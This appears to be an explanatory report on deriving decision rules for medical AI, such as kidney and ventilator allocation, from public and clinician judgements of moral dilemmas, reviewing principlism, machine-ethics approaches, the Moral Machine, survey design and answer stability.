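# Using people's judgements of moral dilemmas to design decision rules for medical AI

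## Medical decisions that need an ethical rule, and the idea of learning it from people

Some medical decisions are partly moral, such as which patient gets a scarce organ, or whether a doctor should accept a patient's refusal of treatment or argue with it. Software now contributes to decisions like these, and its developers have to give it some rule to follow. One proposal is to base the rule on people's judgements of moral dilemmas, which are cases where every available option sacrifices something morally important. Researchers describe such cases to members of the public or to clinicians, ask what should be done, and build the rule from the answers.

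### One kidney, two patients

Suppose two patients could both receive the same kidney. One is 30 years old and had five alcoholic drinks a day before the diagnosis. The other is 70 and had one drink a month. These profiles come from a survey in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020). Doctors can estimate how long each patient would live with the new kidney and how likely the operation is to succeed. They may also be able to say how far drinking damaged the younger patient's kidneys. Even if all these estimates were perfect, someone would still have to decide whether extra years of life for the young should count for more, and whether past drinking should count against anyone at all.

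In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, the philosophers Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) give two reasons why choosing who receives a kidney is a moral decision as well as a medical one. First, some features of patients, such as alcohol abuse or a record of violent crime, carry moral overtones. (A feature is any described property of a patient or case that may affect the answer.) Second, giving a kidney to one patient changes the chances of everyone else who is waiting, roughly 100,000 people in the United States alone. A transplant surgeon told them about a call at 3 a.m., after a donor had died in a car crash. The surgeon was half asleep and had a few minutes to pick a recipient, with no time to open the charts.

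Software that ignores moral considerations can still end up choosing between patients. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors do not match them swap donors with one another, and a program searches for the set of swaps that gives the most transplants. Freedman and colleagues describe a small case with three patient-donor pairs. The first patient has blood type A and a donor of type B; the other two patients have type B and donors of type A. The first pair can swap with either of the others, but not with both, so two patients get kidneys and one type B patient goes without. The standard program treats the two possible swaps as equally good, so which patient loses out depends on morally irrelevant details of the solver.

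### Where software decides, ranks or advises

Software comes closest to deciding in kidney exchange. Algorithms compute the matches in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands because the problem is too large to solve by hand. Committees set the algorithms' priorities, through a process that Freedman and colleagues describe as often opaque. For the surgeon at 3 a.m., Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want software to play a weaker role. Their program would predict what the surgeon would say if better informed and less biased. The surgeon would still decide, but a prediction that differed from their first thought would be a reason to think again, or to call the ethics committee if there is time.

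The natural job for software in allocating intensive-care beds is to rank patients by risk using a severity score, leaving staff to assign the beds. *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots* (Wallach, 2007) lists the products of Apache Medical Systems among the early decision aids. These products gave physicians and hospital managers up-to-date, risk-adjusted information on high-risk patients. Such a score contains no explicit ethics. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest that their kidney method could extend to critical care, but this is not a working system.

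When a patient refuses treatment, the clinician can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Software only advises the clinician on this choice. Wallach mentions an early example, a training and ethics assistant for informed consent that Anderson and colleagues described in 2006. Language models also advise, but often they advise the patient directly, with no clinician involved. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a psychiatric emergency in which the model must recommend either holding a patient against their will or discharging them.

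A medical AI system meant only to advise can end up making the decisions. Wallach expected doctors to grow uncomfortable overruling a machine when lawyers could later read the computerised record, and to move from relying on its advice to relying on it to decide. If that is right, an advisory system needs a defensible rule almost as much as an autonomous one does.

### Four principles and no ranking

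Medicine already has a widely taught ethical framework, so the obvious first move is to program that. The American bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress developed it in the 1970s. In a 1994 restatement Beauchamp, in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics*, describes the four principles as follows:

- Respect for autonomy means respecting the decision-making capacities of autonomous persons.
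- Nonmaleficence means avoiding causing harm to others.
- Beneficence means providing benefits and balancing them against risks and costs.
- Justice means distributing benefits, risks and costs fairly.

The framework is still well regarded. *Toward a Global Bioethics* argues that even the World Medical Association's 2022 code of ethics looks modelled on an account of this type.

Each principle is binding unless another obligation overrides it in the case at hand. The idea goes back to the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who called such an obligation a prima facie duty. In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) gives the example of someone who has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and then has a chance to prevent a serious accident. The promise still matters morally, and would have settled the question if nothing else had been at stake, but relieving distress is more of a duty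 in these circumstances. Ross lists seven such duties (fidelity, reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and not injuring others) and says the list may be incomplete.

When duties conflict, Ross offers one partial ordering, in which not harming people is normally more binding than helping them. Beyond that, the agent has to study the situation until they form a "considered opinion (it is never more)". McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, say Ross denies that there is an algorithm for deciding. Ross anticipated the objection that his theory lacks one, and answered that rival theories are no better off, since someone who wants to maximise the good must still judge, without a formula, whether some amount of knowledge is worth more than some amount of pleasure.

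Beauchamp holds the same view about medicine. The principles have no built-in order of priority, and Beauchamp doesn't consider the room this leaves for judgement a flaw. The principles are applied through balancing and specification. Balancing means deciding which principle should prevail in a particular case. *Compassionate Principlism* repeats Beauchamp and Childress's example of a physician who has promised to take her son to the library while a patient needs her. She asks how urgent the library trip is and whether a colleague could cover. Specification means adding content to a principle until it can serve as a policy. Beauchamp's example is a physician who also does research on patients. A hospital might forbid the double role, or allow it only if the physician tells the patients about it.

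This approach suits a clinician at the bedside, but a program needs someone to do the balancing in advance, for cases nobody has seen yet. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg argue that without some way of resolving conflicts between duties that can be overridden, a computer cannot reach a conclusion about what to do overall. *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) argues that there is a deeper problem, because nobody can weigh the principles without a theory of what is good and bad for people, and principlism doesn't have one.

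Doctors fill this gap in different ways. Chandak and colleagues wrote 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two reasonable recommendations that served some of the four principles at the expense of others, and gave them to 25 physicians. In 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same recommendation. They also put each dilemma ten times to each of twelve language models, since superseded. Eleven of the twelve gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the cases, and they were about as consistent on the dilemmas that split the physicians as on the rest. A patient who consults several doctors about such a dilemma may well hear both recommendations, but one who keeps asking the same model will mostly hear only one, possibly without anyone having decided which it should be.

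### Three ways to build ethics into a machine

The usual classification of methods comes from *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005). *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) uses it to sort 48 systems and calls it the most influential scheme in the field.

In a top-down system, programmers translate the general principles of an ethical theory into code, and the machine applies them to the facts of the case. For the kidney, the code might give the organ to whoever would gain the most years of life. People can predict what such a system will do and can inspect its reasons. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) adds that it is generally easier to verify, since computer scientists have long experience in checking programs that reason with explicit symbols. But choosing the theory is difficult. Absolute rules are easy to program, but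 they give answers most people reject. A rule against lying, for example, would forbid a lie told to save a friend from a murderer. Duties that yield to one another are more plausible, but they again require a ranking that is missing. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) compares absolute rules to an engineer's hard constraints, which a program may never violate, and yielding duties to soft constraints, which it may stretch for the sake of other goals. Programmers still need a formula for when to stretch a soft constraint.

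A bottom-up system starts from cases. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg sketch a pure version in which perhaps a thousand participants each describe a hundred moral problems in their own words and say which option is wrong, then each judge a hundred problems that others wrote. A learning program trains on 90% of the scenarios and is tested on how well it predicts the judgements on the remaining 10%. No one has to choose a moral theory, but the program needs an enormous amount of data because it isn't told in advance which words matter. It may also predict that people would condemn an act but be unable to give a reason that a human would recognise, and a patient who has been passed over for a kidney deserves such a reason. Tolmeijer and colleagues add that the machine may learn the wrong rule, or fail on cases unlike those in its training data.

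Hybrid systems combine the two approaches. In the kidney version that Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg favour, people first say which features of patients should and should not count. Researchers then create dilemmas in which those features conflict, and a program learns from people's choices how much weight to give each one. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg concede that "supervised bottom-up" might be a more accurate name. Because people have already picked the features, the program needs less data and its output is easier to understand. But hybrids still face the objections to both approaches, since someone has to decide which features to include, and poor answers from people will produce poor weights.

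### The Moral Machine

Researchers first asked people for moral judgements on a very large scale using dilemmas about cars. In June 2016 a group launched the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a driverless car with failed brakes and asked what it should do. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports the results. Each dilemma had two outcomes, staying on course or swerving, and each outcome killed one group of characters and spared the other. The site varied nine factors: humans or pets, staying or swerving, passengers or pedestrians, more lives or fewer, men or women, young or old, legal or illegal crossing, fit or less fit, and high or low social status. Each session had 13 dilemmas, nearly all drawn from about 26 million possible combinations.

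The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. For each factor, Awad and colleagues calculated how much it changed a character's probability of being spared, averaged over everything else in the scene. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The difference in probability for age was 0.49, which means that people choosing between a younger and an older group spared the younger one about three times in four. No preference changed direction when the 492,921 users who gave personal details were grouped by age, education, gender, income, politics or religion.

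Countries differed more. The 130 countries with at least 100 respondents fell into three clusters, which Awad and colleagues labelled Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the Southern one, which is largely Latin American.

Awad and colleagues were cautious about how policymakers should use their results, despite the size of the experiment. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had ruled in 2017 that cars must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, which clashes with one of the strongest preferences in the data. Awad and colleagues did not conclude that the commission was wrong. They wrote that policymakers need not follow public opinion, but should be ready to explain themselves when a car kills a child. They called the three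 strong preferences building blocks for discussion, and warned that a self-selected sample of internet users could not settle what any society wants. In their closing pages they go further, and write of making sure that machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences" once a community has decided what it believes. The two positions are hard to reconcile, and later work has the same ambiguity.

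"The Moral Machine Experiment" argued for asking the public mainly because a rule for self-driving cars needs public acceptance. Ethicists might agree on a rule, but it would be useless if people then refused to buy the cars. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg add that in medicine, the public pays for public hospitals and so has some right to see its values represented there. Medical decisions are also harder in one respect, because surgeons can't be certain who will survive a transplant, whereas the Moral Machine told its visitors exactly who would live and who would die.

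### Verdicts, norms and the order of work

In this report, a verdict is one respondent's answer to one dilemma, and a norm is a claim about what ought to be done that is supported by reasons, not only by the number of people who hold it. Visitors to the Moral Machine usually spared the young, which is a fact about their verdicts. The German prohibition on sorting people by age is a norm, whether or not it is correct. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg make the same distinction in their own project. They say that a survey alone can show only which features people think should influence who gets a kidney, not which features really should. Whether norms can be soundly derived from verdicts is a separate dispute.

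Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg divide the work into seven steps, which run from asking people to describe moral problems to improving a model on new scenarios. A system meant for patients needs more at the far end, and the whole sequence then looks like this:

1. Researchers design the dilemmas and the questions. The general term for collecting moral judgements in a structured way is elicitation, and a common form is the pairwise comparison, which shows two options, such as two patients, and asks which should have priority.
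2. They check the answers. One measure is response stability, the share of times a person gives their own most frequent answer when the same case comes round again.
3. They fit a model that turns choices into weights, numbers that say how strongly each feature or principle counts.
4. They settle whose judgements to include and combine them into one ranking, score or decision, a step known as aggregation.
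5. They decide which of the resulting verdicts anyone can defend as norms. This may involve idealisation, which means correcting the answers for ignorance, confusion or bias, or a search for reflective equilibrium, in which principles and case judgements each give way to the other until they cohere.
6. They write a decision rule, an explicit procedure that turns the facts of a case into a recommendation, or they train a model on the verdicts instead.
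7. Before anyone uses the result on patients, they test whom it helps and harms, and whether it is legal.

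## Designing the dilemmas and the questions

A survey designer has to choose the kind of dilemma, the features that distinguish the patients, the form of the question, and the person or machine deciding in the scenario. Each choice affects respondents' verdicts, and some can reverse them.

### Sacrificial cases and allocation cases

Moral psychologists have mostly used sacrificial dilemmas. In the best-known one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto another track, where it will kill one. The choice is between acting and refraining. In an allocation dilemma, by contrast, a doctor deciding which patient receives the only available kidney must act either way. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) note that surveys meant for AI systems usually use allocation dilemmas, and that brain studies have found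 that the two types involve different processes. They consider it unclear whether results from trolley cases apply to allocation dilemmas.

Choosing which of two new arrivals gets a free ventilator is an allocation. Taking a ventilator from someone who is already on it is closer to the trolley case, since the doctor must act against one patient to save another. In *Which factors should be included in triage?*, Wilkinson, Zohny and colleagues (2020) asked the same 763 people in the UK about both situations. When the ventilator was free, up to 93% gave it to the patient with the better chance of survival. When the patient with the worse chance was already using it, up to 86% would move it, and support was lower in every matching case. A survey used to design a rule that covers reallocation therefore needs to include reallocation cases.

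Trolley cases have other faults as a basis for medical rules. *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life*, which presents a set of dilemmas taken from historical events, calls some trolley cases ludicrously unrealistic. It also points out that a respondent may leave the lever alone because they believe killing is wrong or just because they prefer to do nothing, and the answer doesn't show which. Participants spent longer on the historical dilemmas and found it easier to take them seriously. Earlier researchers had found that people judge a trolley decision differently depending on the role of the person making it, but when Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, moved the same problem to a more familiar setting, the effect reversed.

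These are reasons to use allocation cases that resemble the decisions the system will face. Such cases are still hypothetical, though, and people may not act the way they say they would in a questionnaire.

### Hypothetical answers and real choices

Researchers can't allocate real kidneys to test whether people would act as they say they would, so they have used smaller harms. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, brought 192 students one at a time into a laboratory with one mouse in a cage and five in another. An experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine gave no shocks, but only 12 students said afterwards that they had been certain it wouldn't, and most felt very uncomfortable. Another 83 students read a description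 of the same situation and said whether they would press the button. Only 16% of the students in the laboratory chose not to press it, whereas 34% of those who read the description said they would not.

All the students had also rated ten trolley-style dilemmas beforehand. These ratings predicted what students said about the imaginary mice, with an odds ratio of 2.14. For the real decision, the odds ratio was 1.35, too close to 1 to distinguish from no relationship. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have little predictive value for behaviour. However, the ratings did predict how much students doubted their real decision and how uncomfortable they felt.

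Critics questioned the statistics. Plunkett and Greene (2019) pointed out that the students had rated the act and the refusal to act separately, and that the natural predictor of a choice between the two is the difference between the ratings. With that measure, the odds ratio rose to 1.56 (p = .077), and a Bayesian test supported a link and the absence of one almost equally. Two other commentators, Evans and Brandt, noted that a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not show that the groups differ significantly. They tested the difference directly and found that it was not significant. In a reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) rejected the difference score as statistically muddled but accepted Evans and Brandt's point. Their experiment had less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between the groups, so it could not establish whether the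 groups differed.

In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, a later experiment with people instead of mice, 794 participants decided whether to let two people receive a real electric shock or redirect it to a third. According to the paper, answers to traditional dilemmas predicted these choices "moderately", but Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in his own essay on the work, *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*. The conclusion from the mouse experiment was therefore probably too strong, because hypothetical answers do predict conduct, but only weakly.

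This matters less for writing a decision rule than for forecasting behaviour. The mouse questionnaire asked students what they would do, whereas Boerstler and colleagues asked who *should* get the kidney. A person can believe that a surgeon should pass over a friend while suspecting that they could not do it themselves. The shock experiment does reveal a different limitation of the usual survey. Participants faced the same choice twice, and about a third switched the second time, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. Surveys normally present each pair of patients as if nobody had been treated before, so they cannot detect a wish to take turns.

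### Which features to describe

Next, the designer has to decide what to tell respondents about the patients. Researchers can choose the features themselves or ask the public to suggest them. Two UK surveys from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic used different approaches, and comparing them shows how much this choice matters.

Wilkinson and colleagues chose the features themselves, adapting an earlier survey on intensive care for newborns. Their respondents came from market research panels and matched the UK population on age, gender, income, education and employment. They excluded another 317 people who failed an attention check. Each respondent imagined being an intensive-care doctor with one ventilator and two patients who would probably die without it. In 38 scenarios, the patients differed in chance of survival, life expectancy, age, length of treatment, disability or frailty,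 with everything else equal. Respondents could pick either patient or toss a coin.

Most respondents favoured the patient with the longer life expectancy (78–83%). Most also favoured the younger patient (71–79%), even when both patients had the same chance of survival and the same number of years ahead. When the difference between patients was tiny, many chose to toss a coin, including 65% when the patients were aged 71 and 72. Disability divided people more. Although 74% preferred a patient with no disability to one with a profound learning disability, about as many tossed a coin as chose the less disabled patient in the other three disability scenarios. Respondents also chose a policy from behind a "veil of ignorance", knowing that a relative would need a ventilator but not whether the relative would have the better or the worse chance of survival. Here 90% chose to favour the patient with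 the better chance.

*Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?* (Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2022) began with a June 2020 survey that asked 525 UK residents to type in five features that it would be wrong to ignore when allocating ventilators, and five that it would be wrong to consider. The features most often named as wrong to ignore were age (81%), general health (73%) and prospect of recovery (72%). Those most often named as wrong to consider were race (56%), gender (45%) and economic status (41%). Ten people refused to name any relevant feature, and five of them said that picking one would be unfair or discriminatory.

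Researchers can still influence the answers to open questions. The instructions used age as their example, and Chan and colleagues admit that this may be why so many people thought of it. Age also partly stood in for medical factors, since 64% of the explanations for it mentioned matters such as life expectancy or recovery. A survey that lists age but omits life expectancy will therefore mix opinions about the two. Wilkinson and colleagues told respondents that the two patients' prospects were equal, but respondents may not believe such a statement. Wilkinson and colleagues suspect this happened in a control question about race, where 66% tossed a coin but some respondents may have assumed, despite the description, that a Black Caribbean patient would do worse.

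In November and December 2020, Chan and colleagues gave 30 features from the first survey to 505 new respondents, who rated each from −3 (should count strongly against the patient) to +3 (strongly in favour), with 0 for a feature that shouldn't count. Only 3% of people in the open survey had named pregnancy, but 86% counted it in the patient's favour when it was on the list. The share favouring patients with dependents also rose across the three methods: 36% named dependents unprompted, 57% rated them as a reason to treat the patient, and 80% of Wilkinson's respondents chose a patient with three young children over one with none. Memory explains part of the rise, because people with five blanks to fill will leave out things they care about. But the children were the only difference between Wilkinson's two patients, so respondents could either use that difference or toss a coin.

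People are under more pressure to pick a side when they can't choose to flip a coin. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) made this objection to the Moral Machine, whose dilemmas offered no equivalent option. The study asked quasi-representative samples in the United States and the UK how driverless cars should be programmed. Of those who had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% saved the women. In another group, which could also answer that the car should treat both equally, 97.9% gave that answer. The forced choice had produced a strong preference based on gender, which almost everyone wanted the car to ignore when they had the option to say so.

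Some preferences remain even when people are offered an equal-treatment option. Wilkinson's respondents could always choose to toss a coin, but most still chose the younger patient. Perhaps people accept distinctions in a hospital that they reject on the road. It may also be easier to endorse equality as a general policy than to let a coin decide between two particular patients. If designers leave the option out, they cannot tell whether people used a feature because they wanted to or because they had no other way to choose.

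### What each format can reveal

The results of the two UK surveys also differ, seemingly because their questions took different forms. The table compares the results from pairs of patients with the ratings for five features. The percentages exclude scenarios in which the patients were nearly alike, and a positive rating means that the feature counts in favour of treating the patient.

| Feature of the patient | Respondents who chose the other patient (Wilkinson and colleagues) | Mean rating, −3 to +3 (Chan and colleagues) |
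|---|---|---|
| Lower chance of survival | 72–93% | −0.21 |
| Needs the ventilator for longer | 88–94% | +0.35 |
| Older | 71–79% | +0.47 |
| More frail | 60–69% | +0.41 |
| Disabled | 74% (profound learning disability) | +0.44 (moderate or severe disability) |

Four of the five features counted against a patient in Wilkinson's pairs but slightly in the patient's favour in Chan's ratings. Even a low chance of survival counted against the patient for only 51% of Chan's respondents, and 28% counted it in the patient's favour. Chan and colleagues suggest that the 28% saw such a patient as worse off and therefore deserving of priority. They also accept that people who rated frailty as a reason for treatment might still pick the less frail patient if they had to choose. The difference in format is a likely explanation for the conflicting results. Wilkinson's respondents had to turn a patient away,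 and were told that a shorter treatment would free the ventilator for further patients, whereas people who rate features one at a time never have to turn anybody away. Format may not be the whole explanation, because the surveys took place months apart and public worry about full hospitals had eased by the second.

Ratings are good at showing whether people want a feature used at all, because zero is a natural answer, but poor at showing what they would give up for it. Pairwise comparisons force that trade-off and are easy to answer. Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) note in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* that people struggle to put a figure on how much they value something but can generally say which of two things they prefer. However, one answer shows only which option someone prefers, not by how much. If the patients differ in just one feature,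 collecting more answers won't show how that feature compares with another, which Wilkinson and colleagues list among the limits of their survey. They included one case where two features conflicted, in which people chose between a frailer patient of 66 and a less frail patient of 82. The older patient was chosen by 44% and the younger by 31%, a result nobody could have worked out from the separate results on age and frailty.

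A discrete choice experiment presents respondents with such conflicts. They choose between patients who differ in several features at once, and the researchers vary the combinations to estimate the effect of each feature separately. From these estimates, the researchers can calculate how much of one feature makes up for another, such as how many extra years of life would offset five years less on the waiting list. The method can also reveal preferences that people don't state. Chan and colleagues mention an earlier choice experiment on ventilators that found a small but statistically significant preference for patients without disabilities, while in their own ratings only 20% of participants counted disability against a patient. A designer then has to decide whether such a preference reflects what people really think or a bias that they would disown.

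In a person trade-off, researchers ask respondents directly for an exchange rate, such as how many 70-year-olds a hospital would have to save for that to be as good as saving ten 30-year-olds. Someone who answers "twenty" has given each younger patient twice the weight of an older one. Researchers can get this number without a model, but respondents have to produce the kind of magnitude that Johnston and colleagues say people find hard to give. Other researchers ask how strongly a person prefers one option, or whether they would accept a gamble instead of a certain outcome, which require similar judgements.

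Respondents can also judge whole policies. These are closer to what a hospital has to adopt, but a description in words can make it hard to see who loses under a policy. Wilkinson and colleagues discuss a 2020 survey by Buckwalter and Peterson, whose American respondents supported both saving the most lives and treating the sickest first. Those policies conflict whenever the sickest patients are the least likely to survive. Wilkinson and colleagues suspect that some respondents assumed the sickest would benefit most. Comparing two specific patients with stated chances of survival would have corrected that assumption. Johnston and colleagues reduce the problem of hidden losses by describing each policy through its results, as a list of figures for efficiency and fairness. Judging cases one by one has a different drawback, because respondents may never notice that their answers add up to a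 policy they dislike.

None of these formats records people's reasons, but interviews can. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public as they compared patients for kidney allocation. Ten used thresholds or other uneven scales, so that a feature might matter only above a certain level. Some ignored most features to make the choice manageable, and others awarded points. Four changed their minds during the conversation, and six were unsure of their judgements, with some adding that more information about the patients might change them. A table of choices would show little of this, and an unsure person's choice would look the same as anyone else's. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common these habits are, so they are most useful before a large survey, to find out what it should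 allow for.

In public deliberation, people hear information and discuss the problem before judging. Participants in Maryland forums between 2012 and 2014 supported saving the most lives and the most years of life, and the state later based its guidance for scarce ventilators partly on these forums. Participants there and in Texas worried about taking a ventilator from one patient to help another, though 62% in each place accepted it in some circumstances. Discussion gives people time to notice such problems and lets them reject the options they are given. Different communities can still disagree after deliberating. Wilkinson and colleagues list a Minnesota exercise and a series of Canadian town halls in which participants opposed using life expectancy at all.

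Choices between two patients with several conflicting features most closely resemble the task of a system that will rank competing patients. But participants should first answer an open question about which features should count, and then rate those features. Otherwise, the rule derived from their choices will give weight to features that most people want left out.

### More pairs than anyone can answer

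As features are added, there are soon too many possible pairs to ask about them all. With only three features of two levels each, such as young or old, long or short wait, and good or poor prognosis, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patients and 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 pairs, which one person could answer in a few minutes. If everyone agrees which level of each feature deserves priority, only nine of these pairs are dilemmas. In the other 19, one patient has at least as strong a claim on every feature and a stronger claim on at least one. These pairs are still useful for catching people who aren't paying attention.

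Boerstler and colleagues used five features in one of their kidney studies, with between four and six levels each. That makes 2,880 possible patients and 4,145,760 pairs. They showed each participant 60 pairs per session. Eight features with four levels each would make 65,536 patients and more than two billion pairs, which one person would need nearly 700 years to judge at ten seconds a pair.

Most designers therefore show people a sample of the possible dilemmas, often a random one, and use a model to predict their judgements of the rest. If the effects of the features add up, a model of eight features with four levels each needs only 24 numbers, three for each feature, and a few dozen well-chosen pairs per person can provide a good deal of information about them. But if age matters only for patients with a poor prognosis, an additive model will miss this unless the designer thought to include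 that combination.

The alternative, called adaptive elicitation or active learning, is to choose each question based on the previous answers. For example, suppose policy A saves 70% of all patients but only 40% of the oldest, and policy B saves 60% of all patients and 55% of the oldest. A respondent gives some weight *w*, between 0 and 1, to the overall figure and the rest to the figure for the oldest. Policy A is then worth 70*w* + 40(1 − *w*), policy B is worth 60*w* + 55(1 − *w*), and the two are equal when *w* is 0.6. Someone who prefers A must have a weight above 0.6. Asking them to compare two policies that tie at 0.3 would add no information, because their answer is already known. A program that picks questions at random might still ask this question, but an adaptive one would choose policies that tie between 0.6 and 1.

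Johnston and colleagues tested a method of this sort on policies for allocating critical-care beds to COVID-19 patients, using real data from the UK. Their program assumes that a policy's value to a person is the sum of its outcomes, each multiplied by that person's weight for it. It keeps track of every set of weights that fits the answers so far, and after each answer it takes these steps:

1. For each possible pair of policies, it works out which weights would remain if the respondent preferred the first, preferred the second or had no preference.
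2. For each of these answers, it finds the policy that would be worth most under the least favourable remaining weights.
3. It assumes that the respondent will give the least helpful answer, and asks about the pair for which this guaranteed value is highest.

Because people contradict themselves, the program also allows for some error, so that a single odd answer doesn't permanently rule out the respondent's true weights. The allowance grows with the square root of the number of questions.

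The test used 193 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each answered one set of questions chosen by the program and another chosen at random, in an order that varied between people, with unrelated questions in between to clear their memory of the first set. At the end, they chose between the policies that the two sets had led to. This is a good check because respondents judge the recommendations themselves, so nobody needs to know their true weights. Johnston and colleagues report that the program's adaptive questions did 21% better than random ones at recommending policies people valued more.

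The advantage of adaptive questioning depends on how well the program's assumptions fit the respondent. In the simulations of *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), adaptive questioning helped when the answers contained a little random noise but did worse than ordinary questioning when preferences were very unstable. In one simulation, for example, people settled on a view only after the first several comparisons, and those early answers steer all the later questions. Adaptive questioning also brought no gain unless the program's model matched the person's actual way of deciding well. Both problems are realistic, given that a fifth of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed changed their minds as they went along and half used thresholds or other uneven scales. Some warm-up questions that the program ignores would help with unstable preferences,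 and mixing in random pairs would leave some evidence for detecting a poor match. Repeated surveys can measure how often people contradict themselves when asked the same question again.

### Who is supposed to be deciding

Surveys differ in who makes the decision in the dilemma, and designers often seem to treat this as a detail. Wilkinson and colleagues told people to imagine being a doctor, while Chan and colleagues described a doctor who must choose. Boerstler and colleagues asked which patient should receive a kidney, and Bigman and Gray asked how a machine should be programmed. If people hold doctors and machines to different norms, their answers about doctors are the wrong basis for a machine's rule.

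The evidence on whether people hold human and AI decision-makers to the same moral standard is indirect. Gold and colleagues compared human decision-makers in different roles and found that the role affected what people thought the person ought to do, so the decision-maker's identity can matter even among humans. Bigman and Gray offered 993 Americans a choice between two driverless cars. One decided whom to save from features of the situation, such as the number of people in danger, and the other also used age, gender and status. The first car was chosen by 89.9%. Bigman and Gray connect this with other research in which people preferred that machines not make important ethical decisions at all. Keswani and colleagues found milder reservations in their interviews about kidney allocation, where 13 of 20 people thought AI could be useful and 17 wanted it used cautiously, with substantial human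 oversight. They also cite a study by Lima and colleagues in which people expected AI systems to justify their moral decisions to the same extent as humans, which suggests one standard for both, at least for giving reasons.

None of these studies gave two groups the same triage case, with a doctor deciding in one version and a program in the other. That experiment would be easy to add to any of the surveys above. Until someone runs it for the decision in question, a designer should not assume that people would give the same answers about a program as about a doctor.

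Questions that put respondents in the doctor's place may be a problem because some people may answer in a way that avoids responsibility for the choice. One participant in the shock experiment explained leaving things to fate by saying "I did not want to be responsible for who was the victim". Some of the people who tossed a coin for a ventilator may have felt the same. That feeling is understandable, but it doesn't justify having a program choose patients by lot.

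If the software will allocate treatment or rank patients, the question should describe the software, such as "A hospital uses a program to set the order of priority, and these two patients are waiting. Which should the program put first, or should it treat them equally?" A random half of the respondents can get the same case with a doctor in place of the program, to show whether this changes their answers. If the software only advises, as with a patient who refuses treatment, the survey should ask what the doctor ought to do. A separate question should ask whether a program should advise on the matter at all, because otherwise people who object to the program can express that only through their choice of patient.

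## Checking whether the answers are stable and free of irrelevant influences

If a survey asks someone only once which of two patients should get a kidney, researchers can't tell whether the answer reflects a settled view or would change the next day. To find out, they have to show people the same case more than once.

Boerstler and colleagues point out that surveys meant for AI systems almost never check whether people answer similarly on different occasions, although psychologists expect a questionnaire to come with such evidence. Developers also train language models on people's ratings, and according to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the most widely used datasets rarely include two ratings of the same output by the same person. In one dataset that does contain some repeats, one person scored the same neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 and at 54.

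### Measuring stability

The usual measure is response stability. For one person and one repeated case, it is

response stability = (times the person gave their more frequent answer) ÷ (times the person saw the case).

Stability is the percentage of times a person gives their most common answer when shown the same dilemma repeatedly. With two patients to choose from, it ranges from 50% to 100%. Someone who sees a pair ten times and picks patient A eight times is 80% stable, and the other 20% of their answers count as changed.

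A person who tossed a coin every time would have an average stability of about 62% over ten showings, because one side usually comes up more often by chance. A person with 86% stability who is asked twice has about a 24% chance (2 × 0.86 × 0.14) of contradicting themselves, not 14%, because the answers conflict whenever exactly one of them is the unusual one.

### How often people change their answers about kidneys

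In two studies, Boerstler and colleagues asked people to judge 60 pairs of kidney patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients' sides to make people less likely to recognise these pairs. They analysed only the people who gave at least half of the 600 answers requested, which was 19 of the 30 recruited for the first study and 52 of the 82 recruited for the second.

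On the uncontroversial pairs, stability was about 99%. On the four controversial pairs, it averaged between 85.8% and 89.7%, so people departed from their usual answer 10–14% of the time. (The paper's abstract gives a wider range, 10–18%.) Individuals varied widely. In the second study, some people were perfectly stable on a controversial pair and others were no better than 50%. Only 5 of the 52 participants never changed their answer to a repeated pair.

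Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of this instability. Participants in the second study had to confirm each choice in a pop-up window, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of trials. They also took longer over their unusual answers than their usual ones (an average of 13.7 seconds against 9.1 for the most evenly split pair). A better explanation is that some decisions were close. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much priority each participant gave to each patient, and stability on the controversial pairs fell as the two patients' priorities converged (a correlation of 0.43).

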